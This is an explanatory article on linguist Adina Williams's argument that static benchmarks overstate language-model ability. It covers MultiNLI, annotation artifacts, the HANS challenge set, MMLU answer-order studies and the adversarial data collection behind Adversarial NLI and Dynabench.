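# Adina Williams on why static benchmarks mislead about model capability

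## Who Adina Williams is and what she claims about benchmarks

Adina Williams is a linguist and AI researcher who helped build three well-known resources for testing language models: MultiNLI (2017), Adversarial NLI (2019) and Dynabench (2020). A benchmark is a shared test on which researchers compare their models, usually by the share of questions each model gets right. Most are static, meaning their makers fix the questions and answers once and researchers reuse them to score every later model. Williams holds that a high score on such a test often overstates what a model understands. She came to this view as a maker of static benchmarks herself. Much of it appears in papers she signed with many co-authors, so it matters which statements are hers alone.

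Adina Williams trained in linguistics and neuroscience. According to Meta AI's staff page *Adina Williams*, she earned a doctorate in linguistics at New York University, studying how the brain processes syntax and meaning, and joined Facebook AI Research (FAIR) in October 2018. Her Bluesky account, active into November 2025, still listed her as a research scientist in New York, and in July 2025 she advertised a postdoctoral position on her team at Meta.

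The fullest account in her own voice is Potts and Alic's *Podcast episode* (2022), an interview in front of a Stanford class on April 20, 2022. Christopher Potts had also worked on Dynabench, and the questions were friendly. Williams described her doctoral work with magnetoencephalography, a technique that detects the magnetic fields of firing neurons from outside the skull. A typical experiment might test whether the words "red boat" produce a different response from "boat" alone. She saw a similar problem in neural networks, where researchers have to work out how a poorly understood system turns an input into an output. She said neuroscience had taught her to design experiments well and look for confounders, the other causes that could produce the same result. Her complaint about benchmarks is similar, because a right answer can come from understanding or from something else, and both count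 equally toward the score.

### Natural language inference and MultiNLI

The task at the centre of her benchmark work is natural language inference (NLI). A model reads a context, also called the premise, and then a second sentence, the hypothesis. It must decide whether the context entails the hypothesis (if the first is true, the second must be), contradicts it, or does neither, in which case the label is "neutral". Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, give these examples from their dataset, MultiNLI:

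| Context | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| At 8:34, the Boston Center controller received a third transmission from American 11 | The Boston Center controller got a third transmission from American 11. | Entailment |
| Met my first girlfriend that way. | I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later. | Contradiction |
| I am a lacto-vegetarian. | I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy. | Neutral |

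The last pair is neutral because a lacto-vegetarian eats dairy but doesn't necessarily love cheese. One of the four people who checked that label still chose entailment.

NLI looked like a good test of understanding. Williams and her co-authors argued that the only difficult thing a system needs to succeed at it is a thorough grasp of what sentences mean, including quantity, tense, belief and ambiguity. In 2022, speaking for herself, she defended the task as the closest thing to the logician's notion of entailment that untrained people can perform.

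When NYU was looking for a computational linguist, Williams volunteered as a student representative on the hiring committee. The university hired Samuel Bowman, and she sat in on his first course, where he was looking for specialists in meaning to help collect a large NLI dataset. Williams and Bowman built MultiNLI together, with Nikita Nangia as the third author. Bowman later became the main critic of the remedy that Williams and others proposed for static benchmarks. He wrote his criticism with George Dahl, who is thanked in the MultiNLI paper's acknowledgements.

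MultiNLI was itself a response to a test that had become too easy, the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI, 2015). The best models were already within a few points of human accuracy on SNLI. All its contexts came from image captions, which are short and concrete and seldom involve time, belief or obligation. MultiNLI (2017) was another fixed test, but it covered a wider range of language. It has 433,000 sentence pairs from ten genres, about 393,000 for training models and 20,000 each for development and final testing. To make them, 387 crowdworkers read sentences from existing texts and wrote three hypotheses for each, one definitely correct, one possibly correct and one definitely incorrect. Four other workers then labelled each development and test pair, and the majority label was used.

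Models could train on only five of the genres: fiction, government documents, articles from the magazine *Slate*, telephone calls and travel guides. The tests added five more, including the 9/11 Commission's report, fundraising letters and face-to-face conversation. In *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (2017), the report on a competition that used the corpus, Williams and her colleagues call the two test sets matched (the same sources as the training data) and mismatched (sources not in it). The mismatched set tested whether a model's ability carried over to unfamiliar text. It gave less protection against the habits of the people who wrote the hypotheses, because a single pool of workers wrote them for all ten genres.

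MultiNLI looked hard at first. ESIM, one of the best models of the time, got 86.7% on SNLI but only 72.3% on MultiNLI's matched set and 72.1% on its mismatched set. Williams and her two colleagues concluded that there was plenty of room for improvement. In their error analysis, they also found that pairs with a negation were labeled "contradiction" 48% of the time, against about a third for the whole corpus, and that the models did slightly better on these pairs. They suspected that the models were using the negation as a cue.

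### From a harder test to a moving one

Scores on *MultiNLI* soon left little room for improvement. The corpus's web page, by Williams, Nangia and Bowman, lists a best result of about 82% from 2018. By the end of the next year, *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) reported 91% on the development data. Yixin Nie, the first author, had been an intern at Facebook, and Williams was the second of six authors.

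In "Adversarial NLI," Williams and her coauthors explicitly questioned whether models were as good as their scores suggested, and pointed to growing evidence that models exploit accidental statistical patterns in datasets. Instead of building another fixed corpus, they collected examples that people had written to make current models fail, and did so in successive rounds. They contrasted this moving target with static benchmarks, which saturate when scores climb so high that the test no longer separates better models from worse.

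Williams gave Potts and Alic her own account of that moment. MultiNLI seemed saturated, and so did GLUE, a popular collection of language tests, which left the team wondering how to measure progress. She "wasn't comfortable" with the conclusion that models now did NLI as people do. She named no single experiment that had decided the matter for her, but she compared how quickly models had improved on two benchmarks. GLUE had lasted about a year, while the best scores on Adversarial NLI were, as she recalled, still in the high seventies after three years. This comparison is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people had written the Adversarial NLI test questions to defeat models, so slow progress was partly by design. It shows that models still had a good deal to learn in 2022, but it is less useful for judging how much their MultiNLI scores had overstated their ability.

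The third step was Dynabench, a web platform launched in September 2020 to collect such examples on several tasks at once. Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020) argues for the approach by comparing two kinds of exam. A student can prepare for a written exam by memorising many facts, but an examiner who asks unexpected questions in person will find out what the student understands. SiliconANGLE (2020) attributed the post to Williams and her Facebook colleague Douwe Kiela. Engadget's *Facebook's new benchmarking system asks humans to interrogate AIs* credited Kiela with the boldest claim, that the process "cannot saturate", so there is no good reason to attribute it to Williams alone.

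*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), the research paper that followed, lists nineteen authors, with Williams last. By her account, she and Kiela had led the platform's development together.

### The argument step by step

Taken together, the papers and the interview yield an argument with three premises and a conclusion.

1. Scores on fixed tests rise quickly. Kiela and colleagues observe that models once needed decades to pass estimates of human performance on a benchmark and now need a few years. Williams has made the same point alone, about MultiNLI and GLUE.
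2. Models with those scores fail simple examples of the same task. This claim is co-authored. Speaking for herself in 2022, Williams was more guarded: she said that newer models had by then solved many of the artificial test sets that researchers had built to catch them out, and that nobody quite knew why.
3. The tests contain patterns that can replace the skill. This too is co-authored, and both the Adversarial NLI and the Dynabench papers assert it. Williams's own remarks in the interview concern a neighbouring problem. She had gone back to some well-known tests of grammatical agreement and found that sentence length and other factors seemed to affect the results without adequate control.
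4. So the score overstates the skill. Kiela and colleagues say this outright of the standard way of evaluating models. Williams's version was that models were "not quite at human-like levels", even where benchmarks suggested that they might be.

Neither the second premise nor the third is enough without the other. A model may fail on a new example because the example is harder or comes from a kind of text that wasn't in its training data. A telltale pattern in a test shows only that a model could have used it. The case becomes strong when models fail on examples where the pattern no longer predicts the right answer. Even then, the argument doesn't show how much the test overstates models' capabilities, and the test could overstate them all and still rank the models correctly.

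Williams also concludes that tests should keep changing, which does not follow from the other four steps. In the interview, Williams explained that researchers race to beat a benchmark, notice that it has saturated, spend a year building another and then start again. If data collection never stopped, the replacement would always be under way. This reasoning depends mostly on the first premise, that tests wear out quickly. Someone could accept that scores mislead and still prefer to build better fixed tests, which is roughly Bowman and Dahl's position. Kiela and colleagues also wanted to keep fixed tests. They recommended scoring models on every round collected so far and on any good static test.

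### What she leaves open

Williams is less settled on some matters than the Dynabench papers might suggest, including whether a benchmark's makers should publish the answers to the test questions. MultiNLI's answers are private, so researchers have to upload their models' predictions to a website for scoring, and in practice most report results on the development data instead. That was partly why the Adversarial NLI team released its answers. Some of her colleagues also felt that withholding answers implied that honest researchers were likely to cheat. Williams saw advantages in both policies. Hidden answers make it much more certain which model is better, while public ones let other researchers alter the test and study how models react. She told Potts and Alic that she had no strong view and went along with whoever in the group felt most strongly.

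She was also uneasy about the phrase "human-like". She said that people stretch such terms when it suits them, and that no one has decided what a model would have to do to count as equal to a person. But she thought models' success on SNLI and similar tests was a real challenge to linguists, particularly those in Noam Chomsky's tradition, who hold firm assumptions about how humans acquire language.

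In April 2022, Williams told Potts that, "at least for now", she would bet that the methods of the time would not reach full human-level AI, though she added that she might just be a sceptic. One of her reasons was that people speak to convey something, whereas the models of the day had no goals and only produced likely text. Her argument about benchmarks doesn't depend on this opinion, since a test may exaggerate a model's ability whether or not later models match people at everything.

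Her work since then has moved towards what tests measure. In *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023) compared four datasets designed to test compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. They ranked six modelling approaches on 18 versions of the test and found that the rankings differed between datasets. In December 2023, Williams was an invited speaker in Singapore at the first GenBench workshop, on how models generalise. A recording of her talk, *Evaluation after the LLM boom: frustrations, fallacies, and the future* (2023), is available on Underline by subscription. The proceedings include no abstract, and the title alone is not enough to attribute a new position to her.

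Williams's public comments from 2025 are short. In April she relayed a discovery that Google's search AI would explain any invented sentence as though it were a famous idiom if the user typed "meaning" after it. She took this as a sign that language models match "form over fact", and suggested that the word "meaning" leads the system to assume there is an idiom. In June she recommended IntPhys 2, a set of videos that tests intuitive physics, as very hard for models but not for humans. In both cases, models fail where people succeed, but neither case shows that an earlier benchmark score was too high.

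*Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (Gupta, Ross and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the same year with Williams as last author, bears more directly on her view of static tests. Five years after Dynabench, she was also working to repair them. The paper's method deletes questions that are too easy, that models have probably seen in training, or that nearly duplicate others. On three multiple-choice tests, it removed 48% of the questions on average, and the resulting model rankings agreed better with those of Chatbot Arena, where people judge models' answers to open-ended requests.

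## Why a high score can mislead: artifacts, shortcuts and saturation

Annotation artifacts are a fault in the data, shortcut learning is a fault in the model, and saturation is a fault in the scores, though critics of static benchmarks often mention the three together. An annotation artifact is an accidental pattern, left by how people wrote the dataset, that gives away the right answer. It exists whether or not any model uses it. Shortcut learning happens when a model uses such a pattern instead of the skill the test was meant to measure. A benchmark is saturated when scores are too high to tell the models apart.

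In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 100 studies of benchmarks' faults for the European Commission's research centre, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) describe a medical model that used an accident in its data as a shortcut. The model seemed very good at finding collapsed lungs in X-ray images. Many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest drain, the tube doctors use to treat it, and the model was detecting the drain. When researchers removed the images with drains from the training data, its performance fell by more than 20%.

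A benchmark can have artifacts long before it saturates, as MultiNLI did in 2017, when one of the best models scored only 72%. A benchmark can also saturate without artifacts. Suppose good models read handwritten digits almost as well as people do, by recognising their shapes. A digit-reading test would then be saturated, which would be a reason to retire it, but its scores would still be accurate.

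A model can score 95% by mastering the task or by finding a shortcut, and researchers can't tell which from the score alone. They have two main ways to find out. They can write new examples in which the suspected shortcut leads to the wrong answer, or they can hide information that the task requires and check whether the score stays high.

### Artifacts: answering without the context

Natural language inference suits the second method well. Nobody should be able to tell whether the hypothesis "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy" is an entailment, a contradiction or neutral without knowing the context that came before it. A hypothesis-only model isn't given that context, so if it does much better than chance, the hypotheses themselves contain clues to the answers.

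Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) ran this test on SNLI and MultiNLI in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. Samuel Bowman, who had helped build both datasets, was a co-author. They used fastText, a simple classifier that treats a sentence as a collection of words and adjacent word pairs. Without the context, fastText scored 67.0% on SNLI, 53.9% on MultiNLI's matched test set and 52.3% on the mismatched one. Always choosing the most common label would have scored about 35%.

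These figures include lucky guesses. A classifier that could read the label off 31% of MultiNLI's hypotheses and guessed the rest among three labels would score about 54%. By the same calculation, the label could be read off about half of SNLI's hypotheses. The artifacts therefore reveal fewer labels than the raw percentages suggest, though still a great many.

The patterns came from how crowdworkers wrote sentences quickly on request. To produce an entailment, they often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal", or dropped a number. For a neutral sentence, they added a purpose or a cause. For a contradiction, they added a negation or an activity that ruled out the one in the context, such as sleeping, which contradicts almost any other activity. SNLI's instructions may have encouraged this, because their example turned two dogs running through a field into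 "animals outdoors" for the entailment and into puppies running "to catch a stick" for the neutral sentence. Sentence length was also a clue in SNLI, where half of the hypotheses with twelve or more tokens (words and punctuation marks) were neutral. It was a weaker clue in MultiNLI.

To test whether full NLI models benefited from artifacts, Gururangan and colleagues divided each test set into an easy part, which the hypothesis-only classifier had got right, and a hard part, which it had got wrong. The best of three models, DIIN, scored 87.6% on the easy part of MultiNLI's matched set and 64.1% on the hard part. On SNLI it scored 93.4% and 72.7%. The gap is consistent with models using artifacts but doesn't prove it, because some of the easy examples probably involve simple but valid inferences, such as from "dog" to "animal". Gururangan and colleagues argued that artifacts skew the mix of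 examples without making any single example wrong, so they doubted that deleting the easy ones would fix a dataset. Removing the contradictions that contain "no", for example, would leave the word mostly in entailment and neutral examples, making it a new clue.

Stronger models find more of these clues. Nie and colleagues repeated the test with RoBERTa, a much larger language model, after training it on the hypotheses from SNLI, MultiNLI, their own adversarial data and a fact-checking dataset. It got 71.4% on SNLI and about 60% on MultiNLI, where chance is about 33%. Given the context as well, the same kind of model reached 92.6% and about 91%. The context therefore added about 30 points on MultiNLI, and a model that ignored it would not have come near the top of the leaderboard. The test can't show how many of the other 60 points a full model gets from reading both sentences.

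### Shortcuts: the wrong rule and the right answer

Researchers build challenge sets to catch models using shortcuts. Each set is a small test that probes one suspected weakness. The best known for NLI is HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019). They suspected that models predicted entailment whenever the hypothesis reused the words of the context. They tested three versions of this rule and counted how many training pairs in MultiNLI supported or contradicted each one.

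| Shortcut | What the model assumes | A pair on which it fails | MultiNLI pairs for / against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The context entails any sentence built from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 / 261 |
| Subsequence | The context entails any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. | 1,274 / 72 |
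| Constituent | The context entails any complete phrase or clause in it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. | 1,004 / 58 |

HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs generated from thirty templates. The shortcut gives the right answer for half of them and the wrong answer for the other half. McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI, including BERT, then one of the strongest. All four were nearly perfect where the shortcut worked but mostly scored below 10% where it failed, although guessing would have given 50%. BERT failed on every pair that swapped subject and object, such as a judge calling a lawyer and a lawyer calling a judge. Crowdworkers averaged 76% and did about equally well on both halves, and three linguists averaged 97%.

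McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, and the models did very well on HANS. BERT's score on MultiNLI hardly moved, from 84.1% to 84.4%, so MultiNLI scores alone could not have shown which version of BERT could tell who had paid whom in a sentence. The benefit partly carried over to another team's test of comparisons, which used different words and a construction absent from HANS. BERT improved dramatically on the short examples and modestly on the long ones. But when McCoy and colleagues left certain kinds of sentence out of the extra data, BERT sometimes failed completely on those kinds.

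HANS is strong evidence that the models had learned a wrong rule based on word overlap, but weak evidence about how much that rule contributed to their high MultiNLI scores. The context contains every word of the hypothesis in about 0.6% of MultiNLI's training pairs. If the test sets have a similar mixture, the exact rules in the table can account for less than one percentage point of the score. The average HANS score also depends on which templates its makers chose, because BERT got 0% on some of the pairs where the shortcut fails and 49% on others. McCoy and colleagues also cite earlier work in which copies of one model, trained from different random starting points, failed in different ways on new kinds of examples.

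In *UnNatural Language Inference* (2021), Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues, including Williams, tested the same suspicion more broadly. They made 100 scrambled versions of each sentence pair, with no word left in its original position in either sentence. A model that understands sentences should struggle with these. RoBERTa, which scored 90.6% on MultiNLI's matched development set, labeled at least one scrambled version correctly for 98.7% of the pairs.

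That number sounds worse than it is, because a model that picked one of three labels at random would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 attempts. Sinha and colleagues note that the figure approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows. Two other figures are more informative. RoBERTa was right on more than a third of the scrambled versions for 79.4% of pairs, while a random guesser would do this for about half of the pairs. When RoBERTa had been right on the original pair, it was still right on 70.7% of the scrambled versions on average, and it was very confident in these answers.

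Two NLI experts labelled 200 scrambled pairs and got 58.1% and 37.8% right. RoBERTa got all 200 right, but the researchers had selected only pairs that it labelled correctly, so the size of the gap means little. A right answer also isn't obviously a fault, because a scrambled sentence has no settled meaning and a model that can partly reconstruct the original might deserve some credit. Sinha and colleagues found signs that RoBERTa and similar models do reconstruct sentences in this way.

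In their last experiment, the most useful one for judging scores, they trained RoBERTa to be unsure about scrambled sentences. The share of pairs with at least one scrambled version that the model accepted fell from 98.4% to 32.8%. Its accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs went from 90.5% to 90.8%, so again two models that treated language very differently got almost the same score.

All these results are now out of date. By 2019 stronger models were already doing much better on the older challenge sets. On a set of antonym pairs where an earlier model had scored 14.4%, Nie and colleagues got 81.6% from RoBERTa without any adversarial training data, though they had tuned their models on that set's development questions. RoBERTa still scored only about 62% on pairs with misleading negations. In 2022 Williams told Potts and Alic that models had come to do well on many such sets for reasons nobody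 quite knew. She also hoped to put all the sets on one leaderboard, so that every new model would be tested on them. The reason for the improvement matters because a later model might pass HANS by learning grammar or by seeing many sentences of the same type.

### Saturation and the life of a benchmark

The usual example of rapid saturation is GLUE, a 2018 benchmark that included MultiNLI. Williams estimates that it lasted about a year. Soon after BERT appeared, GLUE's makers had to extend it into a harder collection, SuperGLUE. Older benchmarks had lasted much longer. Nie and colleagues estimate that models took about 15 years to reach near-human performance on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and about seven years to surpass humans on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs.

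We can't tell from saturation alone whether models understood anything. On MultiNLI, RoBERTa's 91% was close to the human estimate of about 92%, which left very little room to rank better models. That would have been true even if RoBERTa had learned to reason exactly as people do. Saturation is therefore enough reason to build a harder test, but distrusting the old one requires evidence such as the results on artifacts and HANS, which make it plausible that the scores also overstated the models' skill.

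### Shuffled answers and lucky guesses

In recent years Williams has applied the same doubts to MMLU, a widely used test with about 14,000 four-option questions on 57 subjects. Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, with Williams as the fourth of five authors, asked whether models still gave the right answer when it moved from, say, A to C. They tested ten open models on the original questions and on two shuffled versions. Their metric counts a question only if the model gets it right both in the original order and after a shuffle, and then averages over the shuffles:

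metric = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/M) Σⱼ V₀ᵢ × Vⱼᵢ

N is the number of questions and M is the number of shuffles, here two. V₀ᵢ is 1 if the model gets question i right in the original order and 0 if not, and Vⱼᵢ is the same for shuffle j. Llama-3-70B-Instruct fell from 80.3 to 75.3 and Gemma-7B from 51.7 to 38.0. All ten models did worse, and Gupta and colleagues took this as a sign that MMLU scores are not robust.

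The metric can only lower a score or leave it unchanged, because Vⱼᵢ is never more than 1, so the product is never more than V₀ᵢ. Guessing alone is enough to lower it. A model that knows 60 answers out of 100 and guesses the other 40 among four options would guess ten correctly on average, for a score of 70. Under the metric, a guess counts only if it is right twice, which happens one time in sixteen, so the average score would be 62.5. The model would lose 7.5 points even if it had no sensitivity to order.

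The same calculation works for real models. If a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly, its expected result on the metric is 1.25 times its original score, minus 25. The last column below comes from this calculation, not from the study.

| Model | Original MMLU score | Gupta and colleagues' metric | Expected from blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 80.3 | 75.3 | 75.4 |
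| Yi-34B | 75.8 | 67.7 | 69.8 |
| Llama-2-70B | 69.0 | 58.8 | 61.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 66.4 | 58.0 | 58.0 |
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | 54.7 | 39.8 | 43.4 |
| Gemma-7B-Instruct | 51.7 | 38.0 | 39.6 |

Guessing accounts for the whole drop in the two Llama-3 models and for most of it in the others. The remainder, at most 3.6 points in this table, may not come from the order of the answers either. A model that rules out two options and guesses between the rest would lose more than a model with the same score that guesses among all the options. The study is better read as a correction for luck, which was one of its stated aims. Read that way, it supports Williams's view that scores overstate knowledge, but it hardly affects the ranking, since the only models of the ten to change places were two versions of Mixtral that had been 0.2 points apart.

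A fairer test of order scores each version separately, so the result can rise as well as fall. *The Order Effect* (Guan, Roosta and colleagues, 2025) did this on all of MMLU with two OpenAI models from 2024, and found that shuffling made little difference to the overall score. GPT-4o's F1, which combines two measures of accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, stayed at 0.83 after shuffling. GPT-4o mini's F1 fell from 0.76 to 0.73, but it rose from 0.74 to 0.75 when the prompt included five worked examples.

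A model's answer to an individual question can change when the options are reordered. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) gave four models 1,140 MMLU questions with the options in every rotation, and counted a flip whenever a model did not choose the same answer each time. GPT-4.1 mini flipped on 20.26% of the questions and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 22.54%, while their accuracies were 82% and 84%. Asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason first lowered its flip rate by 7.19 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 7.28 points. These are small models, and the strongest models of 2026 may well flip less.

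Here too, a model with GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy that guessed whenever it didn't know would flip on about 24% of questions. Two other papers support this reading. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) reports that order changes a model's answer more often when the model is less certain, and mostly affects which of its few highest-ranked options it picks. *Maya a1* (2026) found that one specialised model correctly answered 41.6% of the questions on which it flipped and 78.6% of the others. Both papers studied models that answer without reasoning first. For such models, order seems mainly to break ties when they don't know the answer. This adds some luck to the score, but there is little sign that it hides a lack of knowledge on the questions they consistently get right.

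### Easy questions and leaked ones

*Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets*, a later paper by Williams, tries to get more use out of tests like MMLU. It counts a question as easy if seven leading open models all answer it correctly with more than 80% confidence. By that standard, 35% of MMLU was easy, as was 64% of ARC, a set of school science questions. The filter removes 90% of the easy questions. Together with its other checks, this removed 43% of all MMLU questions.

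Scores fell sharply on the remaining questions. Qwen2-72B, for example, went from 84.1% to 74.3% on MMLU. The paper concludes that these datasets are not yet saturated, but almost all of the drop comes from removing questions the model had answered correctly. If a model gets 84 out of 100 questions right and the filter removes 35 of those 84, it is left with 49 out of 65, or about 75%. That part of the drop is not new evidence about what Qwen2-72B knows. The filter did widen the gaps between models, which makes them easier to tell apart, but the rankings of 29 models barely changed. Agreement with Chatbot Arena improved clearly on ARC and slightly on MMLU, and fell slightly on a third test, CommonsenseQA.

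The filter's check for questions that models have seen before resembles the hypothesis-only test. It shows seven models the answer options without the question. If all seven still choose the right option with high confidence, the filter treats the question as leaked, meaning that it was probably in the models' training data. It flagged 4.37% of MMLU and none of CommonsenseQA. The check is strict and may miss many leaked questions. It may also flag some that never leaked, because an artifact can have the same effect. For example, a model can pick the right option because it is the most carefully worded.

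Problem dates provide cleaner evidence of memorisation. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2023 test of GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems added to the site before September 5, 2021, but none added later. An artifact in the wording would be unlikely to disappear on a particular day, so memorisation is a much better explanation. It is hard to know how common this is among newer models because developers seldom publish the necessary figures. An October 2024 study cited in the review found that only 9 of 30 models had a report of how much their training data overlapped with the test questions.

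Leakage also needs a different remedy from artifacts. More careful writing can prevent artifacts, but even a perfectly written question is no longer a useful test once a model has memorised the answer. The model then has to be tested on questions it hasn't seen, either new ones or ones the benchmark's makers have kept private.

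## Tests written to fool a model: Adversarial NLI and Dynabench

Adversarial NLI and Dynabench use a method called adversarial data collection, in which people try to write examples that fool a model. If the model relies on a shortcut, they should eventually find examples on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Researchers can then use those examples to test models and to train better ones.

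### One round, step by step

Nie and colleagues started each round of Adversarial NLI with a model they had already trained on NLI data.

1. A crowdworker, the writer, received a context of several sentences and a target label, such as "contradiction".
2. The writer composed a hypothesis that deserved that label but might lead the model to choose another. The model's probabilities for the three labels appeared at once.
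3. If the model chose the target label, the writer tried again with the same context, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones. If the model got it wrong, the writer explained why the model might have failed.
4. Two other people checked each hypothesis that had fooled the model. If both agreed with the writer, the researchers kept the example, and if they split, a third person decided. Checkers who agreed on a different label could overrule the writer, in which case the example went only into the training data.
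5. The researchers built new development and test sets entirely from confirmed model errors. They put the failed attempts to fool the model into the training set too.
6. They trained a new model on the old and new data together, and the next round began against that model.

Writers earned a bonus for every confirmed error, so they had a reason to be both cunning and correct.

One example from the second round begins with a Wikipedia passage that defines a melee weapon as one for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast to ranged weapons, which act at a distance. The writer's target label was contradiction. The writer offered "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", and the model labeled it an entailment. The first checker chose contradiction and the second chose neutral, but the third agreed with the first, so the example stayed in the dataset. Nearly every word of the writer's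 sentence also appears in the passage, so a model that relied on word overlap would make this mistake, though one example can't show that this model did. The neutral vote is also understandable, because the passage gives the purpose of melee weapons but doesn't quite rule out throwing one.

### Three rounds of results

| Round | Model to fool | Source of contexts | Confirmed errors as a share of all examples | Mean tries |
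|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT, trained on SNLI and MultiNLI | Wikipedia | 18.33% | 3.4 |
| 2 | Several RoBERTa models, trained also on a fact-checking dataset and round one | Wikipedia | 8.07% | 6.4 |
| 3 | Several RoBERTa models, trained also on round two | Wikipedia, news, fiction, formal speech and how-to guides | 8.60% | 6.4 |

The models became harder to fool, but training on adversarial examples was only part of the reason. RoBERTa, a stronger model, replaced BERT after the first round. Before it had seen any adversarial examples, RoBERTa already got 47.6% of the first test set right, even though the set was made up of examples BERT had got wrong. Training on the fact-checking data raised RoBERTa's score to 54.0%, and adding the first round's training data raised it to 68.7%. The rise in mean tries was also partly due to the higher limit on attempts, though the median, which the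 limit affects less, rose from two to four. The slight increase in errors in round three came from the new kinds of text, since the error rate on Wikipedia contexts alone fell to 6.92%.

After the third round, Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on all the data they had. It scored 91.0% on MultiNLI's matched development set and 73.8% on round one's test, but only 48.9% on round two's and 44.4% on round three's. The later test sets contain only examples that had fooled a RoBERTa model, so the gap of more than 40 points doesn't measure how far MultiNLI overstates the model's ability. The models that the writers were trying to fool in rounds two and three scored 19.3% and 20.4% on those rounds' tests, well below the 33% expected from guessing. XLNet, a different model trained on the same data as the final RoBERTa, scored 50.7% and 48.3% on the last two rounds, beating RoBERTa there but trailing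 it on MultiNLI. Results of this kind led to the later criticism that such tests rank models unfairly.

In a better-controlled comparison, Nie and colleagues replaced some of the SNLI and MultiNLI training examples with the same number of adversarial ones. RoBERTa's score on the round-one development set rose from 45.1% to 72.6%, while its MultiNLI score rose only from 89.8% to 90.3%. The MultiNLI score barely reflected a large change in how the model handled harder inferences.

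Adversarial writing did not remove the artifacts. A hypothesis-only RoBERTa, which never saw the contexts, scored 46.3% on round two and 42.8% on round three. The model that also saw the contexts scored only 2.6 and 1.6 points higher, compared with about 30 points higher on MultiNLI.

Nie and colleagues considered two explanations: the training data was poor, or the test was very hard. To rule out the first, they trained RoBERTa on Adversarial NLI alone, about 163,000 examples. It scored about 86% on MultiNLI, matching BERT trained on 943,000 examples from SNLI and MultiNLI. They concluded that the data was good and that the tests were so difficult that even the best models did no better than guessing from the hypothesis alone. They also acknowledged that some bias remains in how people phrase hypotheses, such as using more negation in contradictions.

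This is a reasonable explanation of the full model's low score, but it doesn't explain why the hypothesis-only score was about ten points above chance. A hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI and MultiNLI scored 29.4% and 32.2% on the same two rounds, so the clues it learned from those datasets no longer helped. The new data had different clues, which a model could learn only by training on that data. Writers may have introduced them by reversing familiar patterns to fool the model, which left the reversed patterns in the data.

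### The inferences that fooled the models

Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, examined what the writers had exploited. One expert linguist spent several hundred hours sorting all 3,200 development examples into 40 types of inference under five main headings. The linguist recorded a type only if a person would need it to reach the right label. A second linguist labelled 200 of the examples independently, and the two agreed 92% of the time on the main headings and 75% on the finer types.

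| Type | What it involves | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | Quantities, dates and ages | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% |
| Basic | Negation, comparison, "and" and "or", cause and effect | 31.4% | 41.2% | 50.2% |
| Reference | Working out whom or what a name or pronoun refers to | 24.5% | 29.4% | 27.5% |
| Tricky | Changed word order, implied meanings, wordplay | 29.5% | 29.1% | 25.6% |
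| Reasoning | Outside facts, or a judgement of what is plausible | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because one example can involve several types. Williams and colleagues suggest that numerical examples became rarer in round two because the new model had learned from those in round one. The evidence for this is thin, since the share of numerical examples fell by only 2.3 points between the first two rounds, both drawn from Wikipedia. The large drop came in round three, when the researchers added other kinds of text. Numbers matter in 39.7% of the Wikipedia examples but in only 3.5% of those from fiction.

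Examples that depended on reference were the hardest overall, followed by the tricky and reasoning types. Within the reasoning group, the third-round RoBERTa model had the most trouble with statements of opinion. Outside facts were also difficult, even one as simple as the current year. About six in ten examples need knowledge or judgement that the context doesn't supply, so a model may score low because it lacks a fact rather than because it can't draw an inference.

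### Dynabench and its error rate

Kiela and colleagues began Dynabench with four tasks and adapted the procedure to each. In question answering, people wrote a question about a Wikipedia passage and marked the answer. They succeeded if the model's answer shared too few words with their own. In sentiment analysis, where the model labels a text positive, negative or neutral, some workers edited a sentence from a real review and others wrote one from scratch, and editing produced more varied language. For hate speech, the team hired and trained analysts instead of crowdworkers. For about half of the entries in the later rounds, the analysts also changed a few words so that a hateful statement became harmless, or a harmless one hateful.

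The platform's main measure is the validated model error rate, which is the number of model errors that other people have confirmed divided by the total number of examples collected. If writers submit 100 examples, the model gets 45 wrong, and other people confirm 33 of those errors, the rate is 33%.

| Task | Rounds | Examples | Validated model error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 4 | 170,294 | 33.24% |
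| Question answering | 2 | 36,406 | 33.74% |
| Sentiment analysis | 3 | 19,975 | 35.00% |
| Hate speech | 4 | 41,255 | 43.90% |

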